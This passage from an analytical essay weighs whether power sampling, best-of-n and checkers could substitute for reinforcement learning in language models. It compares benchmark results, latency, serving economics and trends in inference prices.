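Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, a standard setting on language models that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has one continuation with a probability of 40%, or with B, which has three with a probability of 20% each. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling raises the total probability of each opening to the fourth power, comparing 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴, and starts with B 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, comparing 0.4⁴ with 3 × 0.2⁴, and starts with A 84% of the time because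 A leads to the most likely complete answer. In a mathematical argument, power sampling may therefore steer the model away from an opening that has many mediocre continuations and no good one.

Nobody can add up p(x)^α over every possible answer, so the method approximates it by repeated revision:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
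3. The algorithm keeps either the old or the new version. The chance of keeping the new one rises with its probability under p(x)^α, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose it.
4. After ten such revisions the model adds the next block, and the process repeats.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO on MATH500, on HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). These are the percentages correct for two models with 7 billion parameters:

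| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| with low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| with power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| with GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| with low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| with power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| with GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

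The GRPO runs used only mathematics problems, so MATH500 is the fairest test of whether sampling can replace RL on the task the RL was for. Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on that benchmark. It beat GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO models had received no RL on programming, which a developer who cared about programming would have added. Power sampling also had a very large lead on HumanEval with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but that model's RL run seems to have gone badly, since it left the MATH500 score almost unchanged and cut the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

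Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 69.0%. All the revisions together added another 5.8 points.

Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their formula for this multiplier is NT/4B, where N is the number of revisions per block, T is the answer length in tokens and B is the block length in tokens, which gives 10 × 679 / (4 × 192). The GRPO model's answers were about as long, so the method also uses about 9 times as many tokens as that model (k ≈ 9). The formula is an approximation that works best for long answers. Adding up the revisions block by block for a 679-token answer gives a multiplier of about 14.

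The multiplier also grows with the length of the answer, because each revision rewrites on average half of the text so far. With the same settings, a 6,500-token answer would take about 85 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Larger blocks reduce the multiplier but require more revisions per block. More revisions can't close the remaining gap on MATH500, because accuracy stopped rising at about ten per block.

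### Harder problems

Power sampling did worse when other researchers tried it on competition problems. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared it with RL on three small models. On MATH500, power sampling took Qwen2.5-3B from 58.3% to 65.8%, and RL took it to 66.9%. They then gave a newer 4-billion-parameter model two years of AIME and HMMT, another hard competition. Power sampling scored below ordinary sampling on all three tests (27.6% against 29.5% on AIME 2024, for example), while RL reached 40.9% on AIME 2024. The extra compute made the answers slightly worse, and power sampling took considerably longer to run. (All three models had already been through instruction tuning, so none was a base model in the strict sense.)

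They think this happens because a high probability is a poor guide to a good answer. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by at most one, so the most likely answers tend to be short. To test the effect of fully maximizing likelihood, they ran RL with the starting model's own probabilities as the score. Accuracy on MATH500 improved at first, then collapsed to 19.6%. They think power sampling helps partly because it never has enough compute to reach its target. If so, a developer that uses little RL can't count on a larger inference budget to produce better answers.

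Zhang and colleagues found much the same with Karan and Du's sampler. On MATH500 it improved three models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. These improvements are smaller than those Karan and Du reported, partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature. On AIME the sampler gave no consistent gain. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled.

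Several later methods aim for better results with less compute. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls the original method too slow to deploy and reports similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. Such speedups can come from both better algorithms and better software, so *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) rebuilt the original sampler on fast serving software before timing its own version against it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, concentrates revisions at decision points, but it took about as long to run as other power samplers.

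The comparisons with plain best-of-n are mixed. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) reports that its sampler beat best-of-n on the same token budget when each method had to return a single answer. At equal compute, it also beat a single, longer chain of revisions. The largest gains in that comparison were on AIME, so hard problems may be within reach of this family of methods. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) found samplers that use extra compute better than Karan and Du's, but still describes best-of-n as a strong baseline. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that these methods work by searching for likely answers and that the value of α makes little difference. If so, a simpler search that uses less compute might do as well.

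*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the original gains and also applied the method to a model already trained with GRPO, whose MATH500 score rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%. A rival with an RL-trained model would therefore benefit little from adding this particular technique, and the low-RL developer would keep most of its gains relative to that rival.

### The decisions that RL changes

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why sharpening falls short. They sampled from the base model, but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' likeliest next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the success rate on AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the way to the RL-trained model's score.

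No low-RL developer could use this method, since it needs an RL-trained model and runs both models for every token. It does show that the missing ability lies in a small number of token choices, but the base model's probabilities don't reveal the right ones. Opening each answer with "Alright" and using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement gave a success rate of only 14.7%.

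Blind search doesn't help much either. An answer of 6,200 tokens has about 250 such positions, and trying two options at each would produce 2²⁵⁰ answers. A low-RL system would still need the checker to tell good choices from bad ones along the way.

However, part of the gain took almost no extra compute. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of what RL added. The researchers knew which word to use because they had an RL-trained model to copy, but a low-RL developer could look for similar openings by trial and error. Measuring k with a careless prompt will therefore overestimate it.

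### Imperfect checkers

When there is no way to verify an answer, systems often use a majority vote, drawing many answers and returning the most common one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a majority vote over 16 base-model answers got 16.7% of the AIME problems right, averaged over the four years, compared with 19.3% for a single answer from the RL-trained model. The vote used about eight times as many tokens as the single answer.

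In Mittal and colleagues' results, 16 attempts were enough for the starting model to match the RL-trained model's single attempt when a perfect checker chose the answer, but not when the answer was chosen by majority vote. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model solved 40.9% of the problems in one attempt. With 16 attempts, the starting model solved 45.6% with a perfect checker and 37.8% by majority vote. The three results ranked in the same order on AIME 2025 and HMMT.

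Sun and colleagues found four models for which voting over up to 16 base-model answers did not match the RL-trained version on MATH500, whatever the sampling settings. Eight runs of more elaborate searches, which explore a tree of partial answers or revise answers as power sampling does, took 452 GPU-hours, while 24 runs of ordinary sampling took under five.

Using a bad selector to choose among a model's answers can give lower accuracy than using none. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a weak selector choosing among three answers cut one model's accuracy from 45.1% to 33.5% on competition mathematics and from 60.1% to 46.2% on school mathematics. Choosing at random would have left average accuracy unchanged, so this selector must have tended to pick wrong answers.

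Even a fairly good checker puts a ceiling on what more sampling can do. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system keeps sampling until the checker accepts something. The answer is then correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a model answers correctly 5% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, then 51% of accepted answers are correct, however much the developer spends on inference. Harder problems need a much better checker. If the model is correct only 0.1% of the time and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, only 9% of accepted answers are correct. To match an RL-trained model that succeeds on 90% of these harder problems, the checker could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers.

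Checks on single steps can be much cruder, because most steps are already right. In the 20-step task, a checker that misses one error in ten raises success per step from 80% to 97.6%. Success on the whole task is then 61%, compared with 54% for the RL-trained model, and each step takes only 1.2 tries on average. A low-RL design would therefore do best on work that it can divide into easily judged steps.

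### The RL-trained model's own bill

The comparisons so far have measured inference compute in answers from the RL-trained model, but each of those answers may itself take a lot of compute. Toby Ord tried to separate what RL adds at a given answer length from what the longer answers add. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, and assumed that it was developed from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

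Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points fell close to a straight line. At the older model's answer length, this line is above the older model's score, and he attributes that gap to RL. He attributes the rest of the increase, from that point on the line up to the reasoning model's best score, to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
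|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems and more than ten times as many on GPQA. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning, partly by testing the new model with its reasoning switched off. Ord replies that even then its answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the gain they attributed to RL came from length. His straight-line fits can't hold indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100%, but he finds that a curved fit still attributes less of the gain to RL than to longer reasoning.

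If each doubling of reasoning tokens raised a low-RL model's score as much as it raises a high-RL model's, k would be small. On MATH, using 30 times as many tokens raised the score by 28 points, so a 6-point gain would take about twice as many tokens (30 to the power of 6/28). The same calculation for GPQA gives about four times as many.

But Ord thinks RL teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues' results support him. Their RL-trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer, usually to pause and reconsider. When they made the base model write "Wait" whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens, its success rate fell from 10% to about 6%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. It is easy to make a model write more reflective text, but the extra text doesn't help much unless the model has learned where to use it.

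Ord's figures also support the low-RL design. The reasoning model's answers are 30 times as long, so a developer could generate 30 short answers with the older model for the price of one long answer. Where a reliable checker exists, that may be enough to match the reasoning model.

### From school mathematics to long agentic tasks

These experiments cover models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks have a single short answer that a program can grade. The RL runs were also far smaller than those of leading developers, and a longer run may produce skills that no affordable amount of sampling could draw out of the base model. Sun and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which a model solved problems after prolonged RL that the base model missed even with many attempts, and they say their formula is untested at that scale.

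*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in agents that search a small collection of documents. Some of the questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. An agent that can search only once per attempt can't answer these by looking things up, however many attempts it gets. With up to five searches per attempt and 64 attempts, the RL-trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions, and the model it started from solved 77. The gap grew with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics it usually shrinks.

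Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the agent something resampling couldn't recover, but the evidence is thin. The RL-trained agent solved five questions that the other agent missed and missed one that the other solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The two agents performed almost equally well on a single attempt. Their 7-billion-parameter starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, and the RL run used only 200 questions.

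The length of agent tasks is a clearer reason to expect a higher k. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and RL raises success per step from 97% to 99.7%. The agent trained with RL finishes 55% of the time and the agent without it 0.2% of the time, so matching the RL-trained agent by repeating whole runs would take about 350 runs. Reliable checks on each step would still keep k close to 1, not counting the checks themselves.

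Programming often allows such checks, because an agent can run tests after each change and undo a change that fails. But passing tests doesn't prove that a design decision was sound, and a mistake may not show up until a hundred steps later. Other work allows no second attempt. An agent can't withdraw a bad offer it has sent to a supplier and sample another, so the low-RL system has to judge the offer before sending it, with whatever checker it has.

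## How much longer would users wait?

The inference multiplier k measures compute, and the same k can mean very different waits. A low-RL design that needs eight times as much inference might take eight times as long to answer as its RL-trained counterpart, or about the same time, depending on how much of the extra work can run in parallel.

### Serial and parallel inference

Inference is serial when each piece depends on the result of the one before it, as in a long chain of reasoning, and parallel when the pieces are independent, as in best-of-n sampling.

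Suppose an RL-trained model writes 5,000 tokens at 60 tokens a second, so the user waits 83 seconds. Suppose the low-RL design writes eight times as many tokens, using eight times as much compute. If it writes them in sequence, the user waits 11 minutes. If it writes them as eight samples of 5,000 tokens at once, the user waits about 83 seconds plus the time it takes to check the samples.

Sixty tokens a second is a realistic speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises 750 tokens a second for its model GPT-5.6 Sol and calls this up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports a speed of 78 tokens a second for a leading Chinese model.

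Parallel samples rarely finish together, and a system that compares all eight has to wait for the slowest. If the standard deviation of answer length is 30% of the average, the longest of eight answers is typically about 43% longer than average, which increases the wait from 83 seconds to about two minutes. If a checker, such as a test suite, can recognise a correct answer without comparing it to the others, the system can stop at the first answer that passes.

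A low-RL design can even be faster than one that relies more on RL. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiment, four answers from the base model, each half as long, matched one answer from the RL-trained model. At 60 tokens a second, generating the four in parallel would take about 54 seconds, compared with about 108 for the single answer. The 54 seconds doesn't include time to check the answers or any extra time for the slowest attempt.

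Other ways of using extra compute are harder to speed up. Power sampling is mostly serial, because each revision starts from the text produced by the previous one. A scaffold's calls can run in series or in parallel, depending on the task. Suppose each call takes 83 seconds in the earlier example of one planning call, twenty working calls and five reviews. If the working calls are independent of each other, and so are the reviews, the job takes three rounds, or about four minutes. If every call needs the output of the one before, it takes 36 minutes.

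### Why speed costs money

A developer can also shorten the wait by running the model faster, but that raises the cost of every token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how much speed a given budget can buy. His starting point is a model on a single chip. To produce one token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory and do about two operations with each. It can serve a batch of users together, reading the weights once for all of them, so the time per token is

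max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one takes up, B the memory bandwidth (bytes read per second), b the number of users in the batch, and C the chip's operations per second. The first term is the time for reading and the second the time for arithmetic. Dividing the result by b gives the chip time each token costs.

For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight on Nvidia's H100 chip, reading the weights from memory takes about 5 milliseconds, which allows each user roughly 200 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading until the batch reaches about 300 users. Up to that point, adding users makes each token cheaper without slowing anyone down, so a token costs about 300 times as much on a chip serving one user as on a chip with a full batch.

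To generate tokens faster, the developer splits the model across several chips so that each reads only part of the weights. The chips must combine their results about four times in every layer, or about 320 times per token for Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers. Each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds however little data it carries, so the exchanges alone add over 2 milliseconds per token. They take longer as the number of chips grows, and eventually adding another chip makes the model slower. In a simplified version of the calculation, Llama 3 70B peaks at 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s.

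The amount of data in each exchange also grows with the batch. A developer who wants more speed therefore has to serve fewer users at a time, which raises each user's share of the cost of the reading. On the resulting frontier, every gain in tokens per second raises the cost per token.

Two rough scaling rules follow for ordinary (dense) models that answer short prompts:

- Speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's measurements on its PaLM models fit this well, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.
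- Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model only about 26% faster.

Roberts and colleagues advise sampling a small model many times. A low-RL developer who does this benefits from the first rule, under which a 7-billion-parameter model should produce each token about three times as fast as a 70-billion-parameter one. Making up for the missing RL with a larger pretrained model would slow generation under the same rule.

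Long contexts also favour parallel samples, because the chip has to reread stored data about all the text so far for every new token. A larger batch doesn't spread this cost, since each user has a different text. Erdil calculates that rereading costs at least $6.06 per million tokens for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 at a context of 100,000 tokens. In proportion to average context length, rereading would cost about $1.21 per million tokens for a single chain of 40,000 tokens, and about 15 cents for eight separate answers of 5,000 tokens. Some newer designs store much less data. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2.

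Speculative decoding eases part of the tradeoff between speed and cost per token. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting each token leaves the final text as likely as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, Erdil's preferred setup for Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost per token rises by 12%. That would halve the wait for both a serial low-RL design and its rival, so the ratio between their waits would stay the same.

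### What buyers pay for speed

Developers now sell the same model at several speeds, and the prices give some idea of how much users value a faster response. The table shows prices for GPT-6.2 Astra from *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list for late 2026.

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Price of a 5,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batch (within 24 hours) | $20 | 10 cents |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 12 cents |
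| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 14 cents |
| Standard | $40 | 20 cents |
| Fast | $80 | 40 cents |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 60 cents |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | $1.20 |

According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. If GPT-6.2 Astra normally runs at 60 tokens a second and gets the full speedup, fast mode cuts the wait for a 5,000-token answer from 83 seconds to 33. The customer pays 20 cents to save 50 seconds, or $14.40 per hour of waiting. Fast mode is worth buying for someone who earns more than that and waits at the screen for the answer. If ultrafast mode gives this model the 14-fold speedup advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol, it saves another 27 seconds. From March, those 27 seconds will cost 80 cents, or about $105 an hour.

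Customers who stay with the standard service presumably value their waiting time at less than $14.40 an hour. They also turn down a 6-cent discount for an answer within two hours, so they must value it at 3 cents an hour or more. This range is very wide, and the prices behind it reflect OpenAI's costs and spare capacity as well as what customers will pay. A low-RL developer can still use it to compare the extra wait with the extra inference. With k = 2 in sequence, a 5,000-token answer takes 83 seconds longer and uses another 20 cents of inference. At $14.40 an hour, avoiding that wait is worth 33 cents, more than the extra inference costs. For a batch customer, who accepts a day's delay to save 10 cents, it is worth about a hundredth of a cent.

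Anthropic's prices follow a similar pattern. Anthropic charges half the standard rate for batch jobs on Claude Opus 5, and Vercel, a reseller, lists fast mode at twice the standard rate in *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*. Fast mode was more expensive when Anthropic launched it for Opus 4.6, at up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

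Erdil tried to infer the value of speed from the market in 2024. His model matched the speeds and prices of companies that serve open models if customers valued a token in proportion to about the cube of its speed. That exponent of 3 now looks too high, at least for many buyers. A customer with those preferences would pay up to 15.6 times as much for 2.5 times the speed, so they wouldn't stay with the standard service when fast mode costs only twice as much. A customer who does stay behaves as if the exponent were below about 0.76.

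The exponent α matters because a serial design costs k times as much and also takes k times as long to answer. If value is proportional to speed raised to the power α, the design's value for money falls by a factor of k^(1+α). For k = 2, that factor is 3.4 if α = 0.76 and 16 if α = 3. A parallel design that also costs twice as much but adds no delay reduces value for money only by a factor of 2.

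A low-RL developer could also pay to avoid the delay. A serial design with k = 2.5 would answer as quickly as a standard RL-trained model if it ran in fast mode, at five times the price. Drawing samples in parallel is a cheaper way to avoid the delay, and it costs less than k times as much when the prompt is long, because the samples can share the prompt. At OpenAI's prices, one answer of 5,000 tokens to a 20,000-token prompt costs $0.36. Eight answers cost about $1.86, or about five times as much, if the first request stores the prompt for the other seven.

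### Live conversation and interactive work

Voice applications allow the least delay. A spoken reply of 200 tokens takes just over three seconds to generate at 60 tokens a second, and generating eight times as many tokens in sequence would leave the caller in silence for 27 seconds. Sampling in parallel still adds a delay, because a best-of-n system has to finish its candidates and choose among them before it says anything, while an ordinary model can start speaking after its first few tokens.

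The same problem affects written chat to a lesser degree. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, says that developers once considered 10 tokens a second fast enough because people read at about that speed. A user who can start reading at once hardly notices how long the rest takes. For a 500-token reply, a best-of-n system would show nothing for the first eight seconds. The delay matters less when the competing system also reasons at length before it answers.

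Extra reasoning doesn't always improve the result. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that additional reasoning tokens in machine translation raised the cost and lowered a standard quality score by just over one point.

One way around the delay is to use separate models for the conversation and the work behind it. An October edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-Live voice sessions at 5 cents a minute, with a separate charge for the backend model they call. A low-RL system could be that backend for questions a caller is willing to wait for. The voice model would still have to be fast, so latency rules out a low-RL design for it unless k is close to 1.

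Interactive coding is less restrictive because programmers often have tests that can pick out a working answer, and half a program is of little use to them. They clearly still care about delay, since Anthropic recommends its fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes to code, as The Decoder reports. A parallel low-RL design with a quick test suite could keep up, while a serial one with k = 8 would lengthen each 83-second pause to 11 minutes.

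### Work that can wait

Delay matters little to a company that wants to classify a million documents by tomorrow. Each document is a separate job, so even 11 minutes per document fits easily into 24 hours if enough chips are available. The low-RL design still costs k times as much, because the higher-RL design gets the same batch discount.

Some customers accept both a longer wait and a higher price. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra Pro (batch)* describes a mode in which the same model uses far more reasoning tokens, costs several times as much per request and takes much longer. It recommends this mode for hard, high-stakes problems and the ordinary model for everyday coding and chat. But these customers are paying for better answers than the ordinary RL-trained model gives. With a low-RL model that needed the same multiple of inference compute, they would pay more and wait longer for answers only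 as good as the ordinary model's.

Longer waits can be a problem even for research that runs overnight. A serial job that already fills an eight-hour night would take 64 hours with k = 8. People also reorganise their work when their tools get faster. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that with ultrafast mode they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. A laboratory that kept to the overnight schedule would learn more slowly than one that ran several rounds a day.

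### Delay in long agentic tasks

An agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, so small delays add up. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the model writes 500 tokens at each step. At 60 tokens a second, generating them takes 28 minutes. If the model wrote eight times as many tokens in sequence, it would take 3.7 hours. Generating eight samples in parallel at each step would still take 28 minutes, but a five-second check after every step would add another 17 minutes.

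The developer can save most of the extra compute by accepting a little more delay. With a model that gets 80% of steps right, drawing three samples at every step uses three times as much inference compute as drawing one. Retrying only after a failed check averages 1.24 attempts per step, as in the earlier 20-step task. If each check takes five seconds, the task takes 44 minutes with three samples at every step and 55 minutes with retries. For an agent that works in the background, the compute saved is probably worth the extra 11 minutes.

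Whether a longer wait is acceptable depends on who or what is waiting. Sail Research, a company that sells inference, recommends its fastest service when a person is waiting or when one agent turn holds up the next. It offers a discount of roughly 45–65% for background agents and parallel work that can run on a more flexible schedule.

RL-trained agents are also getting quicker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, the new model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A low-RL agent that took twice as long as GPT-6 Astra would be roughly as slow as GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using a few months earlier, before OpenAI replaced it. A low-RL agent that repeated a whole 40-minute task ten times in sequence would take almost seven hours.

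Ten attempts in parallel would still take 40 minutes, provided each can run on its own copy of the computer. A code repository is easy to copy, but a live bank account or an email conversation usually can't be copied. In those cases the agent has to check each action before taking it, which adds to the wait.

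## Do cheaper inference and costlier reinforcement learning remove the pressure?

Cheaper inference and costlier RL both help a low-RL design, but less than they first seem to. The calculations so far hold prices fixed, but inference gets cheaper every year, so a surcharge that looks heavy today might soon be too small to matter. The more expensive RL becomes, the more a developer saves by skipping it.

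### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of the annual fall range from 40% to 900-fold, mostly because researchers hold different things constant.

Epoch AI got the highest figures in a 2025 analysis of prices per token. For scores that had once been records on six benchmarks, it fitted trends to the price of the cheapest model at each date that could match or beat them. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 beat its score on GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) for 12 cents. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, because their long answers make a low price per token misleading, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the models that a low-RL design would have to compete with.

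In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token available at the time, so using more tokens raised a model's cost. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a constant score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. It fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on practice AIME problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, they estimated a 4.7-fold annual fall, but they had only 13 data points and couldn't rule out that the cost had risen.

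Epoch AI has since counted tokens too. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in a 2026 report, and found that the cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year), and slow to 32% a quarter (about fivefold a year) after two years. Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models specifically for these tests, and that real customers save less because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

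Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then tracks the price of constant quality, based on 21,024 list prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The central estimate ranges from 29% to 59% depending on how Zhu treats measurement error and six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. The index fell during 2025 but not between January and July 2026.

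Part of the gap between 40% and 13-fold exists because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest adequate model. But in Zhu's data, even the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 37% a year.

The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also reported a result for the price of a completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. Zhu had measured how many tokens each model uses per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply that measurement to every earlier month. The resulting estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in that price, so they can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold figure.

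### What a general price fall leaves unchanged

If the cost of every token falls tenfold, a query that cost 1 cent with the RL-trained model and 5 cents with the low-RL design will cost 0.1 and 0.5 cents, respectively. The surcharge falls from 4 cents to 0.4 cents, but k is still 5.

Cheaper inference also lowers most of R, the cost of RL, because an RL run consists largely of generating text. Only the parts of R that aren't compute, such as the wages of people who write tasks, stay the same. If all of R stayed fixed, a tenfold fall in c would raise the break-even volume, Q = R/((k − 1)c), tenfold in the low-RL design's favour. Because most of R falls too, the rise is smaller. The token version of the formula contains no price, so cheaper inference doesn't change it.

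If prices fall at a steady rate, a constant k is equivalent to a fixed delay. For example, if a given capability gets ten times cheaper each year, a low-RL design with k = 10 costs as much this year as its rival did last year. The table shows the delay for other values, assuming prices fall at the same rate for both designs.

| Fall in the cost of a given capability | Delay if k = 2 | Delay if k = 5 | Delay if k = 100 |
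|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 3 months | 8 months | 22 months |
| 5-fold a year | 5 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| 40% a year | 16 months | 3 years | 9 years |

A low-RL developer is therefore better off if Epoch AI is right about prices, because many customers use models that are eight months old but few would choose one that is three years behind. Eight months is still a long lag, since another model usually overtakes the leader within weeks.

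### Savings that favour RL-trained models

The decline in inference prices may not apply equally to both designs, although better hardware and serving software help both. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, which would account for only a small part of a 13-fold fall in price.

Other savings come from training. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate technical progress, which they define broadly enough to include better training data and distillation. They looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because anyone can run them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. About a threefold annual improvement remained. Epoch AI also cites distillation of a frontier model's reasoning as a main reason small models have caught up with larger ones, and adds that developers have trained models to reason more briefly.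 Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. A developer that avoids RL and refuses to train on the outputs of RL-trained models would miss some of these savings, so k would rise over time.

Zhu's data also support this. The price of a model already on sale fell only about 7% a year, so nearly all of the decline in the price index came from new models. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025. Zhu attributes 34% of the February drop to DeepSeek-R1 and 13% to OpenAI's o3-mini, and 64% of the September drop to two small versions of GPT-5. All four are reasoning models. The third-largest drop, in May 2025, came from small versions of GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, so prices can also fall without long reasoning.

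A recent change in hardware works slightly in the other direction, making RL a little more expensive relative to inference. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that newer hardware uses more of its capacity when generating text. The scoring and weight updates in an RL run gain less from this. In the earlier example where generation uses 1% of a chip's capacity, the chip time for an RL token would rise from 1.08 to about 1.14 times that for an inference token, which hardly changes the break-even point.

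### Where the savings go

For some uses, a shrinking surcharge does solve the problem. A person who asks 50 one-cent questions a day would pay an extra $730 a year for a low-RL assistant with k = 5. If prices fell tenfold each year, the extra cost would be $7.30 a year after two years, which many people would pay for a safer assistant. A person can read only so many answers, so cheaper inference wouldn't lead them to ask a hundred times as many questions.

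Businesses and software agents have no such limit. If prices fall tenfold and an agent then makes ten times as many calls, the low-RL developer's total surcharge is unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues found that users of the best models have spent more than they saved. The price of a fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much inference, so it costs ten times as much as the old one did.

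Part of that increase may reflect bigger jobs. Redwood Research distinguishes using more compute to do more work from using more compute to do the same work. A day's programming by a model can cost more than an hour's and still be cheap compared with a programmer's wages. In a related analysis, Redwood Research counts a task as affordable only if the model costs less than a set fraction of what a person would, from a quarter down to one thirty-second. A low-RL agent with k = 8 would cost a quarter of what a person does when its rival costs a thirty-second. Both are much cheaper than human labour, but a customer can choose either, and the rival saves another 22% of the human's cost.

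Prices may also stop falling for the most demanding work. Epoch AI warns that if demand keeps growing as it has, a shortage of computing capacity is probably near, especially for agents that handle very long texts. It expects customers who insist on the best models to pay more and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. A shortage would most affect designs that need k times as much inference, since each query would use capacity that could have served k ordinary queries.

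### Diminishing returns to RL

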